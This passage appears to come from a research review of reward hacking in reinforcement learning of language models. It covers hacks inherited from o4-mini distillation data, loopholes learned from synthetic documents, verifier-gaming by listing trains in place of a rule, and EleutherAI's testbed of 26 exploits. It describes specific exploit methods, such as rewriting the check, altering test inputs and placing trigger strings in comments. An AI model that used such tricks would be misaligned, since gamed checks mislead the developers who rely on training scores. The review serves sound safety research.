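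They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Two learned to hack, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the others got better at the game.

The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, in which they fine-tuned the models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. But about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and successful cheats also pass the check.

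The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked. But if a policy reproduced the 1.2% rate in its data, about 9% of groups of eight would contain a hack, which reinforcement learning could then make more frequent. In most of the models, hacking rose sharply within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without the fine-tuning, hacked on 96.3% of test puzzles after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

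The share of hacks in the data mattered more than their number. In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking generally began earlier when the share was higher. Even at 5%, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time, although it had seen only 100 hacks, just over half as many as in the larger dataset.

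Fine-tuning may also determine which hack the policy learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only reason they learned different hacks.

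Removing the hacks before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried.

This matters for reproductions that begin from distilled data, such as DeepScaleR, DeepCoder, Skywork's models and the first stage of Open-R1. Developers usually keep a teacher's response if it passes a verifier, so any hack that passes ends up in the student's training data. The risk is greater for code than for maths, because a maths response can contain a lucky guess or faulty reasoning but can't rewrite the code that checks the answer. DeepSeek has not released the data behind its distilled models, so outsiders can't count the hacks in it. R1-Zero-like training avoids this source of hacks, though the base model's pre-training data may contain similar tricks.

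A model can learn to hack without seeing demonstrations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned models on about 70,000 synthetic articles and blog posts that described three loopholes in a coding environment. The models learned the facts, but this fine-tuning mostly did not make them hack more often. During reinforcement learning, with no mention of the loopholes in the prompt, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models both learned to hack, in two runs each, but OpenAI's 20- and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models did not.

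The researchers had to change their setup to get this result. They sampled larger groups, loosened the clip on probability increases, and switched to harder problems, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. These changes all make a rare hack more likely to appear and spread.

### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a logic task to show that a policy can also hack a rule-based verifier without tampering with it. Each problem describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

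The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains in the problem and checks whether every label is correct. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference, because a correct rule can take many forms. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name will also pass, even though it contains no rule.

The researchers built a second verifier that renames every train and car before applying the rule, but leaves their colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

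They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier used for the reward. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the score with renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

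This is one of the clearest demonstrations of true reward hacking in an open model, because the extra reward disappeared under a verifier not used in training, and closing the loophole prevented the behaviour. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these problems and argue that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. But the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 had that training and never used the shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. This fits the idea that hacks emerge late, but 13 cases from one model are weak evidence.

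### Twenty-six exploits and very little hacking

The non-profit research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. The easiest exploit only requires a certain string in a comment. One of the harder ones requires code that alters the test inputs before the verifier uses them to compute the expected outputs. Every problem description includes a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution is correct.

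The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one published run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were honest solutions with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests missed.

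EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that a tendency to hack doesn't readily generalize from one problem to another in Qwen3 models.

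That may be true, but Qwen3-4B learned the run_tests() hack easily, so the environment probably matters too. The run_tests() hack works on every problem, so each success makes the next one more likely. If 26 exploits are spread evenly over the problems, each works on only about one problem in 26. Its exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' terms, is about 1/26 that of the run_tests() hack, and the policy gains nothing by repeating it on most problems.

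The GPT-OSS results are consistent with this. The 20-billion-parameter model readily used unfamiliar exploits after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but did not learn to hack in the UK institute's runs, where it had been given only descriptions. No model family seems generally prone or resistant to hacking.

### How far planted loopholes resemble accidental ones

The loopholes in the real reproductions were accidental. Logic-RL's designers didn't intend to reward filler between the think tags, and PURE's process model wasn't meant to reward "Thank you." The researchers noticed these behaviours afterwards and had no measurement of how often the policy had produced them before training. Lyu and colleagues' runs help connect these cases to experiments with planted loopholes, because the flaws in their judges were natural and only the policy's habits were planted.

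The sampling requirement applies to any of these projects because it follows from how the algorithm works. The effect of difficulty probably applies too. Lyu and colleagues measured it directly, and hard problems were needed to get hacking within a reasonable time in both the UK team's experiments and the run_tests() testbed. PURE's models also learned to plan without solving, and Logic-RL's models learned to guess, while they were getting many problems wrong.

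Hacking rates such as 79% or 96% are a poor guide to how often an ordinary run would go wrong, because researchers who want to study hacking adjust the problems, group size and prompts until it appears. With a planted loophole, one trick also tends to earn full reward on every problem, which is unusual. Most of these experiments involve code, where a response can interfere with its own tests. There is much less to exploit in a reproduction that trains on maths problems with numerical answers and a rule-based verifier.

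Longer runs, however, give a policy more chances to write a fake answer. Before any training, Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote one about once in 9,200 responses. In a run with no planted answers, it wrote five in 76,800 responses, or about one in 15,400, and never hacked. At those rates, it would write between 240 and 400 fake answers in 3.7 million responses, the point at which the policy in the Hong Kong experiments began to exploit the fine-tuned judge, and between 350 and 580 over a run as long as R1-Zero's. Both ranges fall within the 234 to 804 rewards that preceded a takeover in the shorter runs. The comparison is rough, because the policies differed, no judge accepts every fake answer, and rewards spread over thousands of steps may have less effect than the same number in a few hundred. But it would explain why a policy can take so long to exploit a natural loophole.
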